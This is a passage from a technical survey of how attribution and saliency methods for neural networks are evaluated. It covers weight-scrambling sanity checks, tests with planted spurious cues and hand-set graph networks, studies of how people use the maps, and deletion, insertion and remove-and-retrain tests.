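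The input factor also explains why the results differ for text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed IG with and without the factor x − x′. For the Inception network, maps without it looked random from the third stage of scrambling onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of ordinary IG. For BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, both versions lost their similarity to the original. They suggest that embeddings lack the strong spatial patterns of images, and that positive and negative values cancel when IG sums them for each token.

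They recommend comparing maps with and without the factor, which is useful and takes little compute. But removing the factor permanently would not fix IG, because it would leave only each input's average sensitivity along the path, and these averages do not add up to the change in score.

Keeping the image's outline is also not clearly a failure. In a linear model with random weights, black pixels contribute nothing to the score relative to a black baseline, and brighter pixels tend to contribute more, either positively or negatively. An accurate map of contributions should therefore resemble the image, but this resemblance is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise the object.

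Even a plain gradient can trace outlines in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analyze a network that slides one random 3×3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In an area of uniform brightness, the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant, and it changes where the brightness changes. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced images much like some of the attribution maps.

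### How the task affects the result

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even an untrained network may respond to the digit, and a map for the trained network should highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps from the two networks therefore don't show that the method ignores the network. ImageNet photographs, which often have a single object in the centre, may have the same problem.

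They designed tasks for which a trained network should use a different part of the image from an untrained one. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. They also placed two small photographs side by side, and only one of them determined the label.

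On these tasks, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. When the label depended on an espresso but not on the baboon next to it, the trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while the random network's maps highlighted both. So guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, and Adebayo and colleagues went too far in calling such methods independent of the model.

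That doesn't make guided backpropagation safe for ordinary photographs. If its map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, nobody can use it to tell the two apart, whatever the reason. The evidence from the new tasks is also limited to example images and these two methods. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad.

The network's architecture also matters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) scrambled three networks that find and label objects in photographs, and scored by eye how much the maps changed for 15 detections. The maps came from guided backpropagation and IG, each with and without SmoothGrad. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of IG scored 5, but both versions of guided backpropagation scored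 only 1.

EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and returns the ordinary gradient. In Faster R-CNN, scrambling produced checkerboard patterns that raised the similarity score. Padmanabhan and colleagues say that all the methods pass, but they also describe smoothed guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN as failing. This suggests that "pass" can be defined loosely when people judge maps by eye.

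### Flaws in the scoring and the scrambling

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly when the experimenters scrambled the network. But the same methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient-times-input and IG when the experimenters blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured the drop in the network's confidence. The paper gives two reasons why the scrambling test might penalise good maps.

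One reason is that similarity scores reward noise. For two patches A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero. A program that ignored the network and drew a fresh random map every time would therefore get an almost perfect score on a test of whether maps depend on the network. Gradients of deep ReLU networks often resemble noise, so some of their apparent success may have this origin. The plain gradient does depend on the weights, as we know from its definition. But the size of the change in its map doesn't tell us how much of it came from losing the learned weights.

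The other reason is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to a feature, no change above them can make the network respond to it, so an accurate map should assign the feature no importance before or after the scrambling. For example, when Binder and colleagues scrambled everything above the twelfth layer of the image network VGG-16, smooth areas such as a lake and a patch of grass stayed unimportant in the LRP maps.

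Strong signals also tend to stay important. Suppose a scrambled unit's new weights are random with an average of zero. The unit receives signals from two equally large groups of units, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it. The bright parts of a map can therefore stay in place even though the output has changed.

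Networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer as well as through it, keep even more of the original signal when a layer is scrambled. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes were still strongly related to the original ones. An accurate attribution map should not change much either, because the network hasn't changed much.

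This objection applies to the early stages of the scrambling. It doesn't account for guided backpropagation's results at the end of the cascade or in the X-ray example, where no learned weights were left. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation that the random network may respond to the same outlines is more plausible in those cases.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should only check whether scrambling affects the map, and shouldn't rank the methods that pass. They agree that explanations must depend on the model. They also acknowledge that blurring creates unnatural images, so its results are an imperfect standard too.

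### Repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One of them, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages the maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage the test gives to noisy maps. They found that 50 copies were enough, and that the gradient's maps then appeared more similar before and after scrambling. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that this averaging can remove therefore accounts for only a small part of that gap.

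Efficient MPRT scrambles the whole network and compares the complexity of the maps before and after:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

The test measures an attribution map's complexity by sorting the attributions into bins by value and computing the entropy, which is high when they spread evenly over many bins. A positive score means that the map's entropy rose when the network was randomized. The test needs only two maps per image and doesn't use SSIM.

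Efficient MPRT has its own weakness. It can miss a change in the explanation because its bins record the values of the attributions but not their positions. If all the high values in a map moved from a dog to the wall behind it, and the values themselves stayed the same, the score would be zero.

The new test ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the original results. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues also included a random map as a control, which should come last. It generally scored lower than under the original test, but it still narrowly beat LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad in some settings.

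They then evaluated the tests by checking whether scores and rankings stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, smooth MPRT between 0.53 and 0.69, and efficient MPRT between 0.55 and 0.74. The original never came first in 16 comparisons, but the improvements were modest, many of the differences were within the margin of error, and even the revised tests aren't very reliable.

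All the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so all of them passed if the test is scored as yes or no. A method must pass to explain what a network has learned, because a map that would be the same for any weights can't explain that. But passing isn't enough, since the random map also passes and explains nothing about the network. A method could also respond to every weight and still assign credit to the wrong pixels.

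### Small changes to the input

Other tests check whether the map changes when it shouldn't. The constant-shift test, described earlier, re-encodes the input without changing any prediction. A more common test slightly perturbs the image and checks whether the map changes while the predicted class stays the same.

An attacker can search for the input disturbance that changes the attribution map most. Adebayo and colleagues cite 2017 work by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou as an early demonstration of such manipulation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Dombrowski and others that nearly imperceptible disturbances are enough to manipulate a map.

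Sometimes an attribution changes sharply between nearby inputs because the model's behaviour does. Take f(x) = |x − 1|, which a network can compute with two ReLUs. At x = 0.99 and x = 1.01 the score is 0.01, but the gradient is −1 at the first point and 1 at the second. Both gradients are correct, since raising x by 0.005 lowers the score at 0.99 and raises it at 1.01. The plain gradient is unstable only where the model's slope is, although that slope may describe the model at a scale too small to matter.

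IG from a baseline of 0 gives −0.99 at both points, because the score falls from 1 to 0.01 in each case. But IG can be unstable where the model's score is stable. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), all the credit moves from one input to the other when two nearly equal inputs swap order. This instability comes from IG's rule for dividing the credit. Although the model's local slopes change abruptly, its score and the effect of removing either input barely change.

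One remedy is to smooth the network. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and the maximum over nearby units with a smooth approximation. This reduced "infidelity", the error from using a map to predict how the output will respond to a disturbance. But the map now explains a different function. If we smooth both ReLUs in |x − 1| with log(1 + e¹⁰ᶻ)/10, the slope no longer reverses suddenly, and at x = 1.01 it drops from 1 to 0.05. But the score there rises from 0.01 to about 0.14. Anyone who smooths a network only to explain it should check that its predictions haven't changed much.

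Researchers often summarise this kind of stability as max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map over a set of small disturbances. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured it using five random disturbances of up to 0.02 per input value and averaged the scores over ten examples. IG scored 0.29 on the trained Inception network and 0.32 after they scrambled every layer. On BERT, the score went from 0.33 to 0.28 after they scrambled nearly every layer. So the maps were about as stable after the networks had lost what they had learned as they were before.

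A stable map can therefore be useless. An edge detector would probably do very well on max-sensitivity, because faint noise barely changes the edges of a photograph, but it would fail the weight-scrambling test completely. The two kinds of test are more informative together.

Published comparisons don't always include both kinds of test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compares its own attribution methods with existing ones on VGG-16. Its main table reports max-sensitivity, overlap with the object, and how the output responds when highly ranked pixels are altered, but it doesn't include a randomisation test. IG has a max-sensitivity of 1.07, against 0.38 to 0.57 for guided backpropagation computed at two early layers, where lower values mean more stable attributions. On stability alone, a reader would prefer guided backpropagation, the method whose attributions changed least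 when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the model's weights.

### Retraining and correlated features

Retraining a model on the same data can also change its attributions. This is most likely when two features carry the same information, because the data then don't determine which one the model should use.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, and the correct prediction equals their shared value. One training run might produce the model 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both models predict perfectly. At (1, 1), with a zero baseline, IG and gradient-times-input both attribute 0.9 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂ for the first model, and the reverse for the second.

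These attributions describe each model correctly, since changing x₁ to 0 while keeping x₂ at 1 lowers the first model's score by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1. The instability comes from training, because the data did not determine how much a model should rely on each input. It becomes a problem when someone reads the attributions as facts about the world, for example by concluding from the first model that x₁ is the better predictor.

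*The Attribution Impossibility*, the 2026 result mentioned earlier, concerns rankings of correlated features like these. The example is enough to show why such rankings run into trouble. Suppose we want one ranking that

- matches the order in which each model relies on the features;
- stays the same when we retrain;
- always puts one feature above the other, without ties.

No ranking can do all three here, because one that puts x₁ first is wrong about the second model, and one that puts x₂ first is wrong about the first. The argument requires that retraining can reverse the order, so it doesn't apply if every run favours the same feature, for example because one of the two is less noisy. It also doesn't apply to attributions for a single fixed model.

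Giving up any one of the three requirements removes the conflict, and which one to give up depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a deployed model needs a ranking for that model and can accept that the next version will have a different one. Someone studying the data could average over many retrained models. If both outcomes are equally likely, each feature gets 0.5, so they tie. That average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, though it may not match any of the trained models.

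In photographs, inputs are usually correlated because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Two networks with the same accuracy may therefore rely on different patches of a dog's fur. Before treating a detail in an attribution map as a finding about dogs, it is worth training a second network to check whether the detail reappears.

### When methods disagree

Binder and colleagues observe that different methods tend to give significantly different scores for the same model and input, which makes it hard to know which map to believe. Instability can't explain these differences, because neither the model nor the input has changed.

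The methods often disagree because they measure different quantities. In the earlier saturated example, the gradient gives x₁ nothing because it measures sensitivity, while IG gives it 4 of the 5 points because it measures contribution. These results don't conflict, and someone who needs to know what to change next should use the gradient.

Other disagreements are about how to divide the same quantity. For example, IG and Shapley values divide the score of min(x₁, x₂) differently. Running the model on more inputs can answer more specific questions, such as what happens if x₂ becomes 0, but it can't show which division is right, because both are consistent with everything the model does.

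Some disagreements arise only from how the attributions were computed or displayed. One person may have used 20 steps for IG and another 500, or one may have taken absolute values before drawing the heatmap. It makes sense to rule out such differences first by checking the completeness gap, the baseline, the target score and the treatment of signs.

Combining the maps is not a good general solution. Gradients and IG attributions are in different units, so their average has no clear meaning. Counting how many methods highlight a pixel would count the same result twice when two methods are equivalent, as epsilon-LRP and gradient-times-input are on a ReLU network.

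With many methods to choose from, it is also easy to find a convincing picture. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias when people see highlighted edges that match their expectations. Someone who computes five maps and keeps the one that highlights the dog has picked the map that agrees with their own view of the photograph. Choosing the question, method and baseline before looking at any maps avoids this.

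## Tests in which the right answer is known

Because there is no correct attribution map to compare against, some experimenters build cases where they know which inputs matter. They either plant a feature in the training data that determines the label or set a network's weights by hand, then check whether the attributions fall on the right inputs. Yona and Greenfeld took the first approach with paired photographs, only one of which determines the label.

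A network may not learn to use the feature that experimenters plant in its training data. Suppose every dog in the training data stands in front of bamboo. A network could recognise the dogs by the bamboo, by their ears or by both. If it uses the ears, a map that highlights them is correct, but the map would fail a test in which bamboo is the right answer. Experimenters can check whether the network uses the planted feature without any attribution method. They can show the network the feature alone, delete the parts of the image that should be irrelevant, or add the feature to images that lack it, and see whether the predictions are as expected.

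These checks usually show which inputs determine the predicted class. But an attribution explains a score, which can change while the predicted class stays the same. This difference matters in the first example.

### A digit and an empty block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. In both classes, the null block contains a square patch with diagonal lines, so it carries no information about the label. The position of the signal block, top or bottom, is random.

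The fully connected network and the convolutional network (ResNet18) both reached 99.99% test accuracy. Setting every pixel in the null block to zero changed almost none of the predictions, so the networks were classifying images by the digit. But the gradients highlighted both blocks. The same happened with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

The gradient for one image also highlights places where informative features appear in other images, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. Half the training images have their digit at the top, so the network has to respond to digits there, and the gradient highlights the top even when the current image has its digit at the bottom.

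To test this explanation, Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images that always had the digit at the top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and left the null block almost blank. These networks scored only about 55% on images with the digit at the bottom, barely better than guessing, so they had not learned to read digits there. Shah and colleagues also ruled out leftover effects of the random initial weights, because the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before it and uncorrelated with them.

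### A theorem about leakage

They proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the dataset. Each input has d blocks, where d is even, and a label of 1 or −1. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the label times a fixed vector. Every block also contains a little random noise, and the blocks in the second half contain only noise.

The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. Earlier work showed that if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest correct score in the data as large as possible. Shah and colleagues prove that, if the noise is smaller than 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same nonzero size in every block of the first half and is zero in every block of the second. This gradient therefore shows where a signal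 can occur in the dataset, but not where it occurs in a particular input. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every training run finds this classifier.

The simplest case has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. One of the first five numbers is 1 or −1 and all the others are 0. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies this data perfectly, but its gradient is 1 for each of the first five inputs even when x₂ is 1 and the others are 0. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units also had 100% accuracy and equal gradients on all five.

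These gradients correctly measure sensitivity, since raising x₁ from 0 to 0.1 would raise the score by 0.1. Like the flowers in front of the rooster, they mark places where a change could add evidence. Gradient-times-input gives the expected answer here, assigning 1 to x₂ and 0 to the inputs that are zero.

Multiplying by the input doesn't solve the problem in BlockMNIST because the null block isn't blank. Shah and colleagues found leakage there in IG, SmoothGrad, LRP, guided backpropagation and occlusion. The occlusion result is surprising because this method, like the earlier test with sliding grey squares, highlights a region only if covering parts of it changes the score. So the null block probably does affect the logit a little, even though it almost never changes the predicted class. Some of the apparent leakage in IG may be a real effect of this kind, although a heatmap can make a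 small effect look large.

### Why adversarial training helps

Adversarial training exposes a network to the small input changes that most increase its error. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST and only the one informative number in the ten-number example.

The ten-number example suggests why. Shah and colleagues trained a network to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in each input. If x₂ is 1, lowering each of the first five inputs by 0.35 reduces their sum from 1 to −0.75, so the simple sum now gives the wrong class. Suppose we replace each input x in the sum with

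ReLU(x − 0.35) − ReLU(−x − 0.35)

which ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35. After the same attack, x₂ is 0.65 and contributes 0.30, while the others contribute nothing, so the class is still correct. At the original input, the gradient of this function is 1 for x₂ and 0 for the rest. A network that has to withstand such changes can't afford to respond to small values where there is no signal.

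Shah and colleagues leave for future research the question of how adversarial training reduces leakage in general. Adversarial training also produces a different network, whose clean attribution map doesn't explain the decisions of an ordinarily trained one.

### Molecules and hand-set weights

Setting the weights by hand removes the doubt about what a network has learned. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) does this for 14 graph neural networks, which represent a molecule's atoms as points that pass numbers to their neighbours along the bonds. Each network detects one particular arrangement of atoms and bonds. One of the smallest arrangements has three atoms, not counting hydrogen, and the largest network needs seven layers. None of the arrangements contains a ring, because networks of this kind generally can't recognise specific rings.

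Matuszek and colleagues tested each network on molecules with its pattern and on more than five million without it, including many that resembled the pattern, and found no errors. The correct attribution for a molecule marks every atom in every occurrence of the pattern.

They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pattern atom gets a higher attribution than a randomly chosen other atom, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an uninformative one 0.5. They tried two versions of the networks' final step. One takes a maximum over all atoms and has no upper limit. The other stops at 1 once the network has found the pattern. The averages over the 14 patterns were:

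| Method | Maximum | Output capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 |

The scores of 0.500 are due to saturation. Once the output has reached its cap, every derivative is zero and all the atoms tie. The maximum causes a different problem when a molecule contains the pattern twice, because the gradient passes through only one copy while the answer key counts both. All three methods dropped to 0.870 on one pattern.

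The capped networks suit IG unusually well. Setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as deleting the atom, so the zero baseline represents absence. IG ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns. The main exception was Pattern 4, where it misranked atoms in 173 of 1,137 molecules (15%).

### How integrated gradients credits the wrong atom

Pattern 4 includes a nitrogen atom with two ethyl groups and a short chain leading to an ester group. In one molecule, the nitrogen also carries a methyl group, a single carbon that isn't part of the pattern. IG gives this carbon more credit than it gives two of the pattern's own atoms. Matuszek and colleagues traced the mistake through the weights:

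1. IG multiplies all the atom and bond features by α, which rises from 0 to 1.
2. One unit checks whether the nitrogen has at least four carbon neighbours. Each carbon's message is the product of three features (the carbon's, the nitrogen's and the bond's), so it equals α³. The unit computes ReLU(4α³ − 3).
3. This unit is zero until α reaches about 0.91. Beyond that point, slightly increasing any of the four carbons' features raises it, including those of the methyl carbon.
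4. The increase passes through three later units to the output. Some of these also have thresholds, so the methyl carbon's gradient rises sharply only at about α = 0.96. It peaks near 0.98.
5. IG adds this spike to the methyl carbon's attribution.

The network gives the correct answer with or without the methyl group. It uses one set of units for a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours and another for a nitrogen with four. But when the methyl carbon is only partly present, the output can drop to 0, because the first set switches off before the second switches on. The mistake therefore comes from inputs containing a fraction of an atom, which never occur in real data. This is an example of the earlier objection that the straight path passes through unnatural inputs.

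Matuszek and colleagues then made IG fail more often on purpose. Their one-layer network for a three-atom pattern had perfect IG attributions in all 9,999 test molecules. They rewrote it with six layers, most of which only passed signals on, using neighbouring atoms to do so. The new network made no errors on a million molecules, but its IG attributions were perfect in only 7.6% of test molecules. Their mean AUROC was still 0.97. This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, because the two networks agree on real molecules but not on the scaled-down ones along IG's path.

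Matuszek and colleagues also built a more conventional graph network that looks for fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon with a double bond to oxygen). The gradient scored 0.788, and gradient-times-input and IG both scored 0.708. One reason for IG's score is that this network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros, the same as the baseline, so IG always assigns oxygen zero attribution. The score of 0.999 therefore depends heavily on how the original networks work. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank methods and make no claim about how common these failures are in trained networks.

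### Planted cues in photographs and X-rays

A more practical test is whether attribution maps can reveal that a trained network relies on a spurious cue. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed photographed birds against a sky background and photographed dogs against a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the planted cue.

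The test compared the attribution maps with a mask that covered the background but not the animal. On the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical, the gradient scored 0.62, gradient-times-input 0.69 and IG 0.70. Random maps scored almost zero. So the maps highlighted the background, but we can't tell from these scores alone how much they would have highlighted it for a network that ignored the background.

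A second mask gave higher scores, 0.83 to 0.85 for these three methods. But it weighted the background by each method's own attributions for the background without the animal, so the scores partly measured each method's consistency with itself. Two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08 with the first mask and at least 0.89 with the second.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled for arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

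To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they took images that lacked the cue and that the network assigned to other classes. They then added the cue and counted how many images moved to the planted class. A network counted as reliant if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every class and cue.

They then computed maps for images with the tag and compared them with a mask marking only the tag. These are the SSIM scores:

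| Task | Gradient, reliant network | Gradient, normal network | IG, reliant network | IG, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps of reliant networks match the tag fairly well, as Adebayo and colleagues conclude, but the maps of normal networks match it almost as well. With the gradient on dog breeds, the normal networks' maps match it better. The difference is large only for IG on bone age. Guided backpropagation scored highest for reliant networks on all three tasks, from 0.76 to 0.88, but it also scored 0.61 to 0.81 for normal ones.

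A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. To check a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain it and explaining the class it would favour. Comparing the map with one from a network known to ignore the cue would also help, if such a network is available. For a suspected cue, though, their own check is more direct than any map. They add the tag to other images and count the changed predictions, which measures the tag's effect on the network's decisions.

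### Cues that nobody suspects

An attribution map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues simulated a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. They compared maps of the same untagged images from networks that relied on the tag and from normal networks. They reasoned that if the maps looked alike, the user couldn't tell from them that a network relied on the tag.

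The similarity scores for the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG were between 0.32 and 0.42. By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so these maps weren't very similar. Only the scores for guided backpropagation, between 0.64 and 0.75, fit the paper's argument.

The conclusion may still be right for another reason. A user with one network has nothing to compare its maps with, and wouldn't know from even a large difference to look for a hospital tag. As in the label-scrambling test, comparing two normal networks would have shown how much of the difference came from retraining alone.

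The evidence from blurred backgrounds is clearer. None of the attribution methods reliably showed that a network relied on the blur, even when the experimenters knew what to look for. This makes sense because a heatmap shows where an important feature is but not what it is. If the heatmap highlights the background, the network could be using the blur, the colour or an object in it.

So the usual summary of this research, that maps can confirm a suspected visible cue but are poor at revealing an unsuspected one, needs qualifying. Maps can't reliably confirm a visible cue without a normal network for comparison. Their weakness with unsuspected cues is plausible, but the test on untagged images doesn't establish it. That test also leaves out users who happen to have images with the cue and might notice it by looking at many maps, for instance after clustering them. *Explainer Divergence Scores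 (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues, and argues that some explanations may.

### What people conclude from the maps

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dog photographs with a model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on a spurious cue. With integrated gradients maps, it was 3 for both.

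Most participants noticed that the maps for the reliant model highlighted unexpected parts of the image, but some still recommended it. They were much less willing to recommend models with other defects, such as training on mislabelled examples, and gave these median ratings of 1 or 2. They judged those models mainly by their wrong predictions and paid little attention to the maps.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues warned some of them about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images with the most influence on the prediction, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept chosen by the user. The median ratings were:

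| Shown to participants | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the reliant model from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. The warning did not change that median, though knowing about a cue should have made it easier to spot in a map. Only TCAV combined with a warning led participants to reject the reliant model.

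The ratings are also noisy. Warned participants who saw only predictions gave the reliant model a higher median rating than the normal one. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test plain gradients or IG on these participants. The only evidence on how people use IG maps to find spurious cues therefore comes from the smaller study, where the maps didn't help.

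## Tests that remove the inputs with the highest attribution

Experimenters can plant a feature only in a model they train or build themselves. For any other model, the usual test is to remove the inputs that an attribution map ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Most of the comparisons between IG variants used such tests. The result depends on both the attributions and how the experimenter removes the inputs.

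### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised two versions of the test for image classifiers in 2018. Deletion starts with the full input and masks input dimensions one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, usually by setting each to a fixed value such as zero. Insertion starts with everything masked and restores the dimensions in the same order. Plotting the score after each step gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the result. A good ranking makes the score fall early in deletion, giving a small area, and rise early in insertion, giving a large one.

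Take the function 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄, which ignores a fifth input, x₅. When all five inputs are 1, the score is 10, and the contributions from a zero baseline are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Masking sets an input to 0:

| Inputs masked or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, correct order | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, average of random orders | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
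| Deletion, reverse order | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, correct order | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, average of random orders | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0.50 |

We divide the scores by 10, join the points with straight lines, and take the area under them. Each step is 0.2 wide, so the area for the first row is 0.2 × (½ × 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.30.

Deleting inputs in random order doesn't always give an area of 0.50. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is present and 0 otherwise, as a sentiment classifier might when a review contains the word "excellent" twice. The output falls only when both are gone, so random deletion gives an average area of 0.70, while the best order gives 0.30. A deletion area of 0.60 is therefore better than chance for this model, though it would be worse than chance for the first. A deletion area means little without the random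 result for the same model and mask.

A result better than random shows that the order of the attributions carries information about how the model responds to this mask, but their sizes and signs may still be wrong. Attributions of 100, 3, 2, 1 and 0 would give the same curves as the correct ones, although they make the first input look 33 times as important as the second. If we rank by absolute value, −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 would also give the same curves.

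A method can also do well on these tests on average and still produce bad maps for individual cases. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) ran both tests on a network that forecasts grocery sales from the previous 90 days, using 30 randomly chosen combinations of store and product. On average, masking the inputs with the highest attribution changed the forecast faster than masking in random order. The average gap between the curves was 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion. Both gaps were statistically significant, but their standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.44. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the ranking did worse than random order for nearly one combination in five on deletion and more than one in four on insertion. Kechyn presents the results as support for a method that withholds groups of inputs in turn, but also mentions a random background sample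 for SHAP, so the ranking may have come from SHAP instead.

### Masked inputs are unnatural

The main objection to these tests is that a masked input is unlike the training data. If we black out a third of the pixels in a photograph, the classifier's score may fall because the image is strange, even if those pixels were not evidence for the class. Sundararajan and colleagues had this problem in mind when they chose to assess attribution methods with axioms instead of experiments.

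Comparing with random order removes part of the problem, because random masks also make the image strange, though not always in the same way. A speckled gradient map scatters holes across the photograph, while a smoother map cuts out one solid patch. The scattered holes may disrupt the network more, and the speckled map would then do well because of its mask's shape. Srinivas and Fleuret reduced this disturbance by replacing the lowest-ranked pixels first, which leaves the important parts of the image in place if the map is good.

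The fill value matters for the same reason that the baseline matters in IG. IG from a black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution even when the model relies on them, and a deletion test that fills with black can't reveal this error, because painting a black pixel black changes nothing. More generally, a test that replaces inputs with zeros favours methods that compare the input with zero.

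### Removing and retraining

In 2019, Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim proposed an answer to the objection, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed fraction of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
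4. Repeat this for larger fractions, for other attribution methods and for random rankings.

The new network trains on masked images, so they are no longer unusual for it. A large fall in accuracy then suggests that the masked pixels carried information that the remaining ones lacked.

On several large image datasets, the gradient, guided backpropagation and IG did no better than random rankings. Ordinary SmoothGrad brought no improvement, although it takes more computation. Two variants clearly beat random rankings: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance across the noisy copies. Both discard the signs, so their success is not evidence that the signs of a gradient map are right or wrong.

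Retraining is a problem because it tests a different model from the one that produced the attributions. In the earlier example, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, giving 0.9 to x₁ was correct for the model 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂. But if we remove x₁ and retrain, the new model can use x₂ and predict just as well, so the correct attribution would fail ROAR. Photographs contain much of this redundancy, and Hooker and colleagues' retrained networks still classified many images correctly with most of the pixels removed at random.

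The mask can also reveal the class. If an accurate map highlights exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise, and accuracy then stays high because the map was good.

ROAR's results are now mainly of historical interest. They concern the image classifiers of 2019, and they measure how much information the pixels carry about the label rather than how much a particular network uses them. Retraining a large language model for every method and masking level would also take far too much compute.

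### Masking tokens in a language model

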